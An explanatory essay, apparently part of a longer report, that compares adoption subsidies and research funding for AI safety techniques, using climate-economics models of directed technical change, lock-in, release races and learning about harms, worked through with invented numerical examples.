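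These figures exaggerate the effect for most techniques. AI developers buy computing for many other purposes, so one safety measure will hardly change the price of computing, especially if it is as cheap to run as Anthropic's current filters. The problem is more serious for a technique that generates several answers to every question, or for a subsidy that covers most of the industry when chips are short.

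### What the researchers would otherwise have done

Displaced research is a loss only if it was worth doing. *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, 2009) took up this question by examining what American companies gave up when they did more energy research. Earlier climate models had relied on assumptions about displacement. Some held the number of researchers fixed, so that each new energy project replaced another project, while others assumed no displacement. This choice explained much of the difference between their results.

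Popp and Newell looked first at whole industries between 1973 and 1997. When energy research grew across the economy, industries that did little of it, such as food and textiles, did not cut their own research. So the money for energy research did not seem to come from unrelated sectors. For industries that did a lot of energy research, the data were too poor to tell.

They then used patents to follow individual companies. Among 31 firms working on alternative energy, each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of other kinds, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. They found no such loss among 13 car makers, but were less confident in that result because there were so few firms. A shortage of money may explain the difference. The alternative-energy firms took out more patents after their sales rose, which suggests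 that they had promising projects they could not otherwise afford.

The most useful finding for AI is that clean research seems to have mostly replaced research that would have made fossil fuels cheaper. In 12 oil refining companies, years with a larger share of alternative-energy patents had a much smaller share of refining patents (a correlation of −0.70). From 1973 to 1987, the share of patents on drilling wells also tended to fall as the alternative-energy share rose. The link with pollution-control patents was weaker. These are only correlations, and shares that must add up to 100% tend to move against each other anyway. Later patents cited the alternative-energy patents about as often as the refining patents, so the switch did not clearly reduce the value of the research to other inventors.

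If the same thing happened in AI, displacement could make a research subsidy more effective. Suppose funded researchers cut the cost of the safe technique by 10 cents, and would otherwise have cut the cost of the cheap technique by 3 cents. Without the subsidy, the cost gap would have widened to 33 cents and safe use would have fallen to 17.5%. With it, the gap is 20 cents and safe use is 50%. The subsidy has narrowed the gap by 13 cents, although only the 10-cent saving is visible. But if the researchers would otherwise have found an equally good saving on the safe technique for another employer, the subsidy has achieved nothing.

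Which case is more likely depends on whom the funder hires. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that developers spend far more on capabilities than on safety, so a programme that attracts general machine-learning engineers will mostly take them from capabilities work, while one that needs people with years of experience in alignment will mostly take them from other alignment projects. A funder could learn a lot by asking applicants what they would do if it turned them down.

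### More tasks in total

A subsidy can also lead people to use AI more. In the example, the 10-cent adoption subsidy leaves developers and their customers $3.75 million a year better off, or 3.75 cents a task. If competition passes all of this on to customers, the effect is about the same as cutting the average price of $1.075 by 3.5%. Some customers will respond by giving AI systems more work, and not all of that work will use the safe technique.

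The size of the response depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which total use grows when the price falls by 1%. The table is based on the assumption that developers divide new tasks between the techniques in the same proportions as the old ones. It compares the subsidy with a $0.10 charge on each task that uses the cheap technique. Both policies reduce the net cost gap to $0.20 and so bring the safe share to 50%.

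| Elasticity of demand | Total tasks with subsidy | Cheap-technique tasks with subsidy | Total tasks with charge | Cheap-technique tasks with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 50 million | 100 million | 50 million |
| 1 | 103.5 million | 51.7 million | 94.2 million | 47.1 million |
| 3 | 110.5 million | 55.2 million | 82.6 million | 41.3 million |

Without either policy, developers use the cheap technique on 75 million tasks. The subsidy cuts that number by about 20 million even with an elasticity of 3. Growth in use reduces the subsidy's benefit somewhat more when the benefit is measured in harm, because the safe technique does not remove every risk. If a task causes an expected 60 cents of harm with the cheap technique and 10 cents with the safe one, the subsidy reduces total harm by $12.5 million when use doesn't grow and by $8.8 million when the elasticity is 3.

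Growth in total use becomes a bigger problem when a subsidy changes few decisions. Suppose developers already use the safe technique on 60 million of 100 million tasks, and a 10-cent subsidy leads them to switch only another 5 million. Nearly all of the money then works as a general price cut, worth about 5% of the average price. With an elasticity of 2, total use grows to nearly 111 million tasks. The safe share rises from 60% to 65%, but the number of tasks using the cheap technique falls only from 40 million to 38.7 million. With an elasticity of about 2.7, that number would not fall at all.

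Research has the same side effect. A 10-cent saving on the safe technique gives customers the same $3.75 million as the subsidy, so total use grows by the same amount. If all the new tasks came from people attracted by the safe technique itself, neither policy would add tasks that use the cheap technique.

The charge, by contrast, makes AI services more expensive. That is an advantage if the extra tasks would do more harm than good, but a drawback if most of them are useful and harmless. Customers might also move to developers outside the government's reach. A private foundation cannot impose a charge at all.

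A government could combine the two by charging 5 cents for each task done with the cheap technique and paying 5 cents for each task done with the safe one. The net gap would again be $0.20. With total use at 100 million tasks, the charge would raise the $2.5 million needed for the payments. Customers would be worse off by little more than 1% of the average price, so total use would hardly change. Fischer and Newell's limit on average emissions, with tradable permits, works in much the same way.

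### What draws researchers to one technology

Companies mostly direct their research to whatever they expect to earn the largest return, so a policy that changes those returns can redirect far more research than the funder pays for. Economists call this directed technical change. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. For example, inventors made air conditioners cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, then made them more efficient after the oil price rises of the 1970s.

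The standard model comes from Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. An economy produces its output from a clean input and a dirty one, each made by workers using machines. Every year, each scientist chooses to improve either clean or dirty machines, and each improvement builds on earlier ones. Dirty production damages the environment, which recovers slowly and collapses for good if the damage goes too far. The reward for clean research, relative to dirty research, is

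(η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

Here η is the chance that research succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who make it, A is the quality of the machines, and α is the share of machines in production. The subscripts stand for clean and dirty. The price term attracts scientists to the more expensive input, which is usually the less advanced one. The labour term attracts them to the larger market, because a better machine sells more copies there. The last term attracts them to the more advanced technology, where a given percentage improvement is worth more.

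Suppose, for example, that α is one third, that success is equally likely in both fields, and that clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution is 3, meaning that buyers use 3% more of the clean input, relative to the dirty one, when its relative price falls by 1%. The price effect then doubles the reward for clean research relative to dirty research, and the productivity effect halves it, so the two cancel out. The market-size effect reduces the reward for clean research to 40% of that for dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty machines and the clean ones fall further behind.

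A research subsidy can reverse this. If it raises the earnings from clean research to just over 2.5 times what they were, all the scientists switch. If their work then improves clean machines by 10% a year, clean machines overtake dirty ones in about eight years. By then clean machines have the larger market, so research stays clean after the subsidy ends. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues are more optimistic than economists who expect climate policy to last forever.

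The result depends on how easily one input can replace the other. When α is one third, a temporary subsidy is enough to prevent a disaster only if the elasticity of substitution is at least 1.5. Below that, the intervention must be permanent. With an elasticity of 3, dirty production eventually falls by about 9% a year once all research is clean. With an elasticity of 1.2, it keeps growing by nearly 2% a year, even though nobody is improving dirty machines. Clean progress makes the whole economy richer and its machines cheaper to build, including the dirty ones, so buyers who can't easily replace the dirty input want more of it.

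Even with easy substitution, the best policy in the model includes a tax on the dirty input as well as a subsidy for clean research. The subsidy determines which machines will be better in ten years, but only the tax directly reduces dirty production in the meantime. A tax alone could also redirect research, since a smaller market for dirty goods discourages research on them, but it would usually have to be higher and would reduce consumption today by more than the current damage justifies. With both policies in place, the subsidy can eventually end if people care enough about the future, and so can the tax if substitution is also easy enough.

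### Do AI techniques meet these conditions?

The model's market-size effect suggests how an adoption subsidy might redirect research, although the model does not include one. In the invented example, developers use the safe technique on 25 million tasks and the cheap one on 75 million. A discovery that saves a cent a task is worth $250,000 a year if it applies to the safe technique and $750,000 if it applies to the cheap one. With the 10-cent adoption subsidy, developers use each technique on 50 million tasks, and the same discovery is worth $500,000 for either. A research subsidy could equalise the incentives instead by paying two thirds of the cost of research on the safe technique.

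This works if the safe technique is a separate system that replaces the cheap one, as solar power replaces coal. A filter is added to an ordinary AI system. A discovery that cuts the cost of the ordinary system by a cent per task saves money on all 100 million tasks, with or without a filter, and is worth $1 million a year. The adoption subsidy raises the value of a discovery that cuts the cost of the filter by a cent from $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Even if developers used the filter on every task, the two discoveries would only be worth the same. Filters therefore can't draw researchers away from ordinary AI the way a superior clean technology draws them away from a dirty one.

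Acemoglu and colleagues considered a similar case, in which scientists make existing machines either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies for cleaner machines could still prevent a disaster, but they had to be permanent, and they slowed long-run growth by drawing scientists away from work on productivity. This version is probably the better guide for filters and monitors. Their costs may still fall so far that developers will pay the remainder themselves, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's filters. That happens because the extra cost becomes small, not because research becomes self-sustaining.

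Systems designed from the start to be safer, such as the one LawZero is building, come closer to the optimistic case. To fit it fully, they would have to do the same work as ordinary systems, and customers would have to be willing to switch for a modest difference in price. A customer who needs correct proofs won't switch to a system that is worse at mathematics, but one who needs polite replies to complaints might. A temporary subsidy could therefore succeed in markets where substitution is easy and fail where it is nearly impossible.

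AI also differs from the model in how much knowledge the two techniques share. In the main version of the model, better dirty machines do not help anyone build better clean ones, but AI developers would probably use many of the same chips, training methods and data for both the safe technique and the cheap one. This keeps the safe technique from falling too far behind to catch up, but it also means that progress on the safe technique will often help the cheap one. Pham and Le (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Environment through Technical Change*, extend the model to AI as an advance that helps both clean and dirty production. Although they start from an estimate that clean production gains three times as much, they conclude that AI may not prevent an environmental disaster unless the government also intervenes temporarily.

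The eight-year wait may be the hardest condition to accept. In the climate model, a temporary research subsidy works only if the environment starts in good enough condition to survive the damage done before clean technology takes over. Some harms from AI might also build up gradually, but a single catastrophic accident would not. If continued use of the cheap technique carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of one within eight years would be 7.7%, however well the research went. This is a reason to reduce use of the cheap technique now, with a charge or an adoption subsidy, while research continues.

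### When nobody knows which technology is safer

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone knows which input is dirty. With AI, a technique that looks safe may have dangers of its own. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, examines this problem in a model inspired by the debate on AI regulation. The model uses no data, and it compares bans, taxes and liability but not subsidies. Two technologies, A and B, compete for a fixed pool of scientists, so attracting scientists to one always takes them from the other. Each may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using it.

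Without intervention, too many scientists work on whichever technology is ahead. A scientist who moves to the leading technology considers the average reward there but ignores how much the move reduces the other technology's chance of success. That supports the usual case for subsidising the lagging technology. But Gans also finds situations in which society should put more scientists on the leading technology even after learning that it is harmful, which he calls doubling down.

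Suppose that each successful round of research adds 1 unit of benefit, and that a harmful technology does 1.4 units of harm however advanced it is. A, the leading technology, has advanced once and is known to be harmful, so using it now does more harm than good. A second advance would bring its benefit to 2, for a net benefit of 0.6. B, the alternative, has not advanced at all, and a first advance would bring its benefit to 1. If there is a 40% chance that B is harmful too, its expected net benefit after that advance is 1 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.44, and most scientists should work on A. If the chance is only 20%, the expected net benefit is 0.72, and most should work on B. A funder that backs the alternative just because the leading technology has a known fault may therefore choose badly.

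This argument transfers poorly to the most dangerous AI systems. It holds only if the benefit grows with each advance while the harm stays the same, but a more capable AI system can usually do more damage. In Gans's model, if harm grows in proportion to quality, no amount of progress can make a technology that does more harm than good worthwhile. The argument also fails if the harm in the example exceeds 2 units, because even the improved version of A would not be worth using. Gans accepts that bans become more attractive when harm is that large.

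For moderate harm, he finds that holding users and suppliers liable after harm occurs works at least as well as taxing technologies already known to be harmful, which in turn works at least as well as banning their use. Banning research is worst, because people keep using the harmful version that already exists. Liability does well because it also makes people consider harms that nobody has confirmed yet. The tax doesn't apply to B while its dangers are unknown, so too many people use it. A subsidy for B at a rate fixed in advance would lead to even more overuse. A funder could reduce the risk by reserving the right to stop or reclaim payments if a supposedly safe technique proves harmful.

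In the model, adoption subsidies also have an advantage that the earlier calculations left out. If people learn about harm only through use, paying some of them to use B produces information about B. Suppose the chance that B is harmful starts at 40%. If half the economy uses it for a period and no harm appears, the chance falls to 25%. If nobody uses it, the chance stays at 40%, however much cheaper research has made it. Gans also considers a version in which research itself can reveal harm, and laboratory tests of AI systems already reveal some. Neither method helps much with rare disasters. If a harmful technique had only a 1% chance of its harm showing up in a year of use, a year without trouble would lower the estimate from 40% to 39.8%.

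## How timing decides which subsidy speeds safe deployment

Whether a safety technique prevents harm depends on when it is ready, when developers adopt it, and when they deploy a system dangerous enough to need it. An adoption subsidy can make developers adopt a technique sooner, but not before it exists. Research can make the technique ready sooner, or cheap enough for developers to adopt without an adoption subsidy.

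Suppose a technique will be ready in two years, developers would adopt it in four, and dangerous systems will arrive in three. An adoption subsidy that brings adoption forward by a year would get the technique into use just in time. If the technique would instead take three and a half years to develop, paying developers to use it could not get it into use in time. Research funding that made it ready a year sooner would help, but only if developers then adopted it within six months.

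The arrival of dangerous systems isn't fixed either, because developers can use what they gain from a subsidy to build more powerful systems faster.

### How the ranking changes with the deadline

In the invented example, a funder has $10 million and wants as many additional tasks as possible to use the safe technique before a deadline. It can spread the money evenly over the years as an adoption subsidy, or pay for research that cuts the cost gap by 10 cents after two years.

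| Deadline | Adoption subsidy | Research certain to succeed | Research with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39 million | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 50 million | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 57 million | 25 million | 12.5 million |
| 5 years | 66 million | 75 million | 37.5 million |
| 10 years | 77 million | 200 million | 100 million |

Research that is certain to succeed overtakes the adoption subsidy when the deadline is about four and a half years away, and research with a 50% chance of success overtakes it at just under eight years. The adoption subsidy also does better with a longer deadline, because a lower yearly rate makes each additional task cheaper, but it improves much more slowly than research does.

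The ranking can change again if only the last year matters, for instance because systems are harmless until then. The funder could wait and pay a 10-cent subsidy in that year alone, for $5 million. Research would lead to the same use that year but cost twice as much. If the dangerous period lasted three years, the subsidy would cost $15 million and research would be cheaper, provided it started at least two years before the danger. Adoption payments are therefore the better choice when the danger is short and its date is known, but research is better if the danger lasts longer.

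Nobody knows the date, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures time from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering. Its 2026 estimate is that at full speed it would take another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses these figures in an economic model and allows at most 12 months of delay, which makes 30 months in total. (This is Li Gan, not Joshua Gans, whose work on the direction of innovation appeared in the previous section.)

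A two-year research project that began when the Automated Coder arrived would finish six months too late if AI development continued at full speed, and six months early with the full delay. A new grant programme might use up much of that time before research began, since the UK's Alignment Project took nearly seven months to award its first grants. Automated researchers could shorten the work, at least on problems they can already measure. These figures exclude the wait for the Automated Coder, which may be years longer or shorter than a funder expects.

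Suppose the funder has to choose now and thinks the deadline is either one year or ten years away. If it spends the $10 million on adoption at once, it gets 39 million additional safe tasks in either case. If it spends the money on research that is certain to succeed, it gets none with a one-year deadline and 200 million with a ten-year deadline. Research therefore has the higher expected total if the ten-year deadline is more than about 20% likely. But a funder that fears an early catastrophe may reasonably accept a lower expected total to avoid having no protection if the deadline is near.

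### Waiting for a cheaper technique or a later subsidy

Developers also respond to what they expect a funder to do. Adoption often requires up-front engineering work whose cost a developer can't recover, so the prospect of a cheaper version next year can be a reason to delay.

Suppose a developer carries out 10 million tasks a year and would gain 4 cents a task from the costly technique after covering the cost gap. Fitting the technique into its systems costs $600,000, which it would recover in 18 months. Then the developer learns that funded researchers will probably release a much cheaper version in a year, and that this version will need its own $600,000 of engineering. The current version would now bring in only $400,000 before the new version replaced it, so the developer waits and keeps using the cheap technique for another 10 million tasks. If the new version were two years away, the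 current one would bring in $800,000 and the developer would adopt it at once.

A funder can avoid this delay by subsidising adoption while the research continues. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 cents a task for one year would be enough, far less than the 20 cents that each additional task costs under the 10-cent subsidy. The funder could also ask the researchers to make the new version fit the same connections as the old one, so that developers don't pay for the engineering twice.

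An adoption subsidy can also cause delay, depending on its rules. A subsidy that starts next year and covers all use gives developers no reason to wait, because early adopters will collect it too. But if it pays 10 cents only for use above the previous year's level, a developer that adopts now would gain $400,000 this year and lose $1 million next year. The funder can remove this incentive to wait by using a year before it announced the scheme as the baseline. A grant towards the engineering costs would also cause delay if it excluded earlier spending and covered more than two thirds of the $600,000.

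### Lock-in

Early support can have effects long after it ends. Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann studied this in *Learning or Lock-in* (2012), using a model of the world economy with a fixed limit on total carbon emissions. In the model, fossil fuels compete with two carbon-free technologies. One is mature, like nuclear power or hydropower, and always costs about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The other starts at about 28 cents, but its cost falls with experience and reaches 9 cents by 2100 in the main case.

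Society would do best to start using the improving technology early. But firms in the main case ignore 60% of the benefit of what they learn, because it goes to others. So they stay with the mature technology for too long, and the improving one takes 20 years longer to reach a tenth of the energy supply. This lock-in reduces the world's consumption over time by 0.6%. In other plausible cases the loss is between 0.4% and 3.4%.

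Kalkuhl and colleagues found that lock-in requires three conditions together:

- Firms don't get the full benefit of learning, or they demand an extra return because future policy is uncertain.
- Buyers can easily replace one technology with the other.
- The improving technology costs more today but will cost less later.

If buyers see the products as different, some will pay extra for the new one, and producers gain experience by serving them. Losses are then only about 0.2%. Electricity has no such niche because it is the same product whatever its source.

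A carbon price didn't solve the problem, because it helped both carbon-free technologies and the mature one was cheaper. Requiring a share of energy to come from any carbon-free source didn't help either. Subsidising the improving technology for 25 years, starting in 2010, cut the loss to below 0.2%. The best starting date depended on how quickly the technology improved. The subsidy had to start at once if productivity rose by 25% with each doubling of experience, but its first 15 years made little difference if productivity rose by 17%.

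A subsidy 1% below the best rate lost most of the benefit because it left the new technology slightly too expensive, while a subsidy 1% above the best rate did almost no harm. A government that wrongly expected fast learning paid a high subsidy and cut it too soon, which reduced the loss only from 0.60% to 0.48%. Every subsidy based on a wrong learning rate still did better than no subsidy.

Similar conditions could arise between two AI safety techniques. Customers may not notice which method a developer uses to block dangerous requests, so nearly all developers would use the cheaper one. An adoption subsidy open to any certified technique would then go mostly to the method that is cheapest now, much as the general requirement for carbon-free energy favours the cheapest source. A subsidy for a newer method could prevent this, but the funder would have to know that the newer method was better.

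A subsidy's gain must also be worth its cost. Suppose a law requires a safe technique on all 100 million yearly tasks. A mature filter adds 10 cents a task and never gets cheaper. A new design adds 30 cents a task after its first 25 million tasks, and this added cost falls by 20% with each doubling of experience. A subsidy covering the difference would cost about $27 million and take more than seven years to bring the new design down to 10 cents. Over the seven or eight years after that, the new design would save only about $9 million over the filter. The subsidy therefore makes sense only if the new design is also safer, and even then research that closed the gap in two years for less than $27 million would be better. If the deadline were five years away, the subsidy wouldn't make the new design competitive in time.

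### When competing developers release too early

The date of deployment depends partly on competition. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this with two firms over two periods. Each firm has an AI technology that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm can release its technology in the first period or hold it back for beta testing, which detects an unsafe technology with probability β. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, but the firm can then withdraw it to prevent further harm.

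For a single firm, profit from a safe technology is 1 per period, and liability for a catastrophe is L. If the firm values both periods equally, it expects to earn

release now: 2(1 − λ) − λL

test first: (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L

provided that it would release the technology after a clean test. Suppose L is 1 and the test catches 80% of unsafe technologies. If λ is 60%, releasing now earns 0.20 and testing earns 0.28, so the firm waits. If λ is 52%, it releases now. Early release also reveals whether the technology is safe, which is why a firm may choose it even when it expects to lose money in the first period.

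Competition adds a reward for being first. If one firm releases early and its technology is safe, it keeps a share k > ½ of the market in the second period. The two technologies may also share faults because developers build them in similar ways. The correlation ρ measures how closely their risks are linked, from 0 for independent risks to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose that λ is 55%, L is 1, tests are perfect, k is 80% and ρ is 0.8. The firms' expected profits are:

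| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.250 | 0.130 |
| Firm releases early | 0.270 | 0.200 |

Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. A stronger first-mover advantage makes it more likely. A higher correlation does too, because the first-mover advantage matters only if both technologies turn out to be safe. When the correlation ρ is 0.5 instead of 0.8, both firms waiting is also a stable outcome, but each will still release early if it expects the other to.

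The opposite problem arises when tests are poor and each firm can learn from its rival's release. In one example, the risks are identical, λ is 62%, k is 60%, and the test catches 70% of unsafe technologies. If both firms wait, each earns about 0.03, and if both release early, each earns 0.07. But a firm that releases alone loses 0.01, while its rival watches what happens and earns 0.15, so neither wants to go first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, measured against the firms' joint profit. But waiting is best for society as a whole if catastrophes do enough harm to outsiders and the two periods matter about equally.

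With L at 1 and both periods weighted equally, the firms may race when λ is just above 50%. As the technology gets riskier and λ rises, they may instead wait for each other. Above about 73%, neither would release early even if they cooperated.

### Adding subsidies to the model

Choi and colleagues leave out spending on safety and do not study subsidies, so the results below are inferences from their formulas.

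Both firms wait when λ is 55%, tests are perfect, the risks are independent, and k is 70%. If a subsidy leads both to use a technique that lowers λ to 52%, early release becomes the better choice for each, so both skip the tests. Each system then has a 52% chance of causing a catastrophe, although testing would have caught every unsafe one. The result is the same whether the funder paid for adoption or for the research that made the technique affordable. A large enough improvement would still be worthwhile, but a small one can do harm by making firms willing to release too soon.

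An adoption subsidy can have this effect even if the technique does nothing. If λ stays at 55% and the subsidy leaves firms with a gain of about 6% of a safe system's profit, both release early to collect the subsidy for longer. A funder can reverse the incentive by paying for testing before release. In the case shown in the table, paying each firm that waits slightly more than 0.02 would make waiting the better choice for a firm that expects its rival to wait. Paying just over 0.07 would make waiting better whatever the rival does.

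Research into better tests helps only when the advantage of being first is modest. Suppose the risks are identical, λ is 55%, and research raises the share of unsafe technologies that tests catch from 70% to 95%. If k is 60%, one firm releases early without the improvement and neither does with it. If k is 80%, both release early either way, although waiting would now earn them more. In that case, the funder would have to combine better tests with a payment for using them, or with a rule.

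A subsidy for one named technique may also give all developers the same weaknesses, which raises ρ and makes a race more likely. Research on several techniques could lower ρ. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open AI models and for academic researchers' access to computing power, partly to increase this diversity.

The model applies much better to faults that end when a company withdraws its product than to an AI system that people can no longer control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models that more extreme case. In its model, a worse shared catastrophe does not delay deployment. Firms always deploy earlier than is best for society, but the resulting loss to society shrinks as safety research nears completion.

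### Why faster adoption isn't always better

Even without a race, a society may do best to adopt a new technology slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. For example, if the technology starts with a 30% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would then arrive at a rate of 10% a year, one year without a disaster lowers that chance to 28% and ten years lower it to 14%.

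A sector should adopt the technology when

gain in current output > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is here the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Suppose that the new technology produces 10% more than the old one, but in a disaster would do damage worth 1.5 times the old output. Let λ be 10% a year, η be a half, the discount rate be 5%, and growth be 1% with the old technology and 3% with the new. The sector should then wait until μ falls below 4.4%. If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead, the threshold falls to 3.1%, because the damage grows with the technology's power. The version published a year later, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), limits this surprising result to large damages.

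Both subsidies can make AI services cheaper, so they could speed up adoption that is already too fast. If the safe technique has unknown risks of its own, the same reasoning favours subsidising it first in uses where a failure would do little damage. A single rate for every sector is poorly suited to this. Companies have little reason to follow this order themselves, because the uses most harmful to society aren't always the most harmful to the companies that adopt them.

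Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harm simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that. In his two-period model, AI brings a benefit b and, if it is harmful, damage d, which is greater than b. People discover harm only through use, and more use makes discovery more likely. If they can undo adoption, full adoption at once is best when

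chance of harm ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own formula for the payoff implies a plus.) With b at 1, d at 2 and δ at 0.9, the limit is about 66%. Without any learning it would be 50%. So it can be worth accepting an expected loss at first in order to find out.

If people can't undo adoption, the highest chance of harm at which full adoption is still best falls to about 34%. At a 40% chance, the best plan is to start at about 78% of full adoption and expand if no harm appears. Waiting becomes even more attractive if laboratories can find the harm without anybody using the system.

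A filter that a developer can switch off in an afternoon is a good candidate for early adoption payments, because mistakes are easy to correct. A new kind of AI system needs more laboratory research before anyone pays for its wide use, because companies would rebuild their products around it.

### Which subsidy should come first

If AI speeds up AI research, the temporary peak in the safety tax that Owen Cotton-Barratt describes could arrive within months, before anyone has found a cheap solution. That would leave little time for research begun at the peak, so a funder has reason to pay for research early and keep some money for adoption.

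Suppose the cost gap in the invented example is 10 cents now, rises to 60 cents for one year of rapid progress, and then falls to 5 cents. Developers use the safe technique on 75% of tasks before the peak, none during it, and 87.5% after it. If a funder spread $20 million evenly over ten years, the $2 million available in the peak year would raise safe use to only about 9%. If the funder saved the whole $20 million for that year, it could pay 40 cents a task and raise safe use to 50%. If research had already lowered the peak gap to 40 cents, reaching 50% would take only $10 million. Research that achieved the same reduction a year later would be too late to help during the peak.

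Another reason to start research early, in Gan's models, is that safety knowledge protects every later system. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers how an AI laboratory should divide its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. When safety research takes computing power from customers, it should usually take relatively more at the beginning. In the main scenario, such a plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is instead 25%, the plan lowers it to 14%. The 75% and 25% figures are assumptions, not estimates from data.

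In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the danger from the final system is about 57 times the permitted level. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even if the laboratory used all its computing power for it. Gan finds that the laboratory can do much of this work before it develops more capable systems. A pause near the end cannot undo the risks that the laboratory has already taken. Because computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts development a year late can keep the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers.

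The case for early research is weaker if research will soon be much cheaper. Suppose a project would take two years and $10 million if it started today, but automated researchers could start it a year from now and finish in one year for $5 million. A funder that waited would get the result on the same date for half the price. The risk is that the automated researchers arrive late or can't work on the problem at all. Funding for the benchmarks they depend on is the least likely to be worth delaying.

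Adoption payments shouldn't all wait for the peak either. Some techniques already work against present dangers, and using them now can lower their cost. A funder also needs time to define a unit of use, train auditors and find out how developers cheat. It could do this by running a small programme for existing filters while the research continues. If the peak then lasted only a few months, the funder could raise the payment rate at once instead of spending those months writing the rules.
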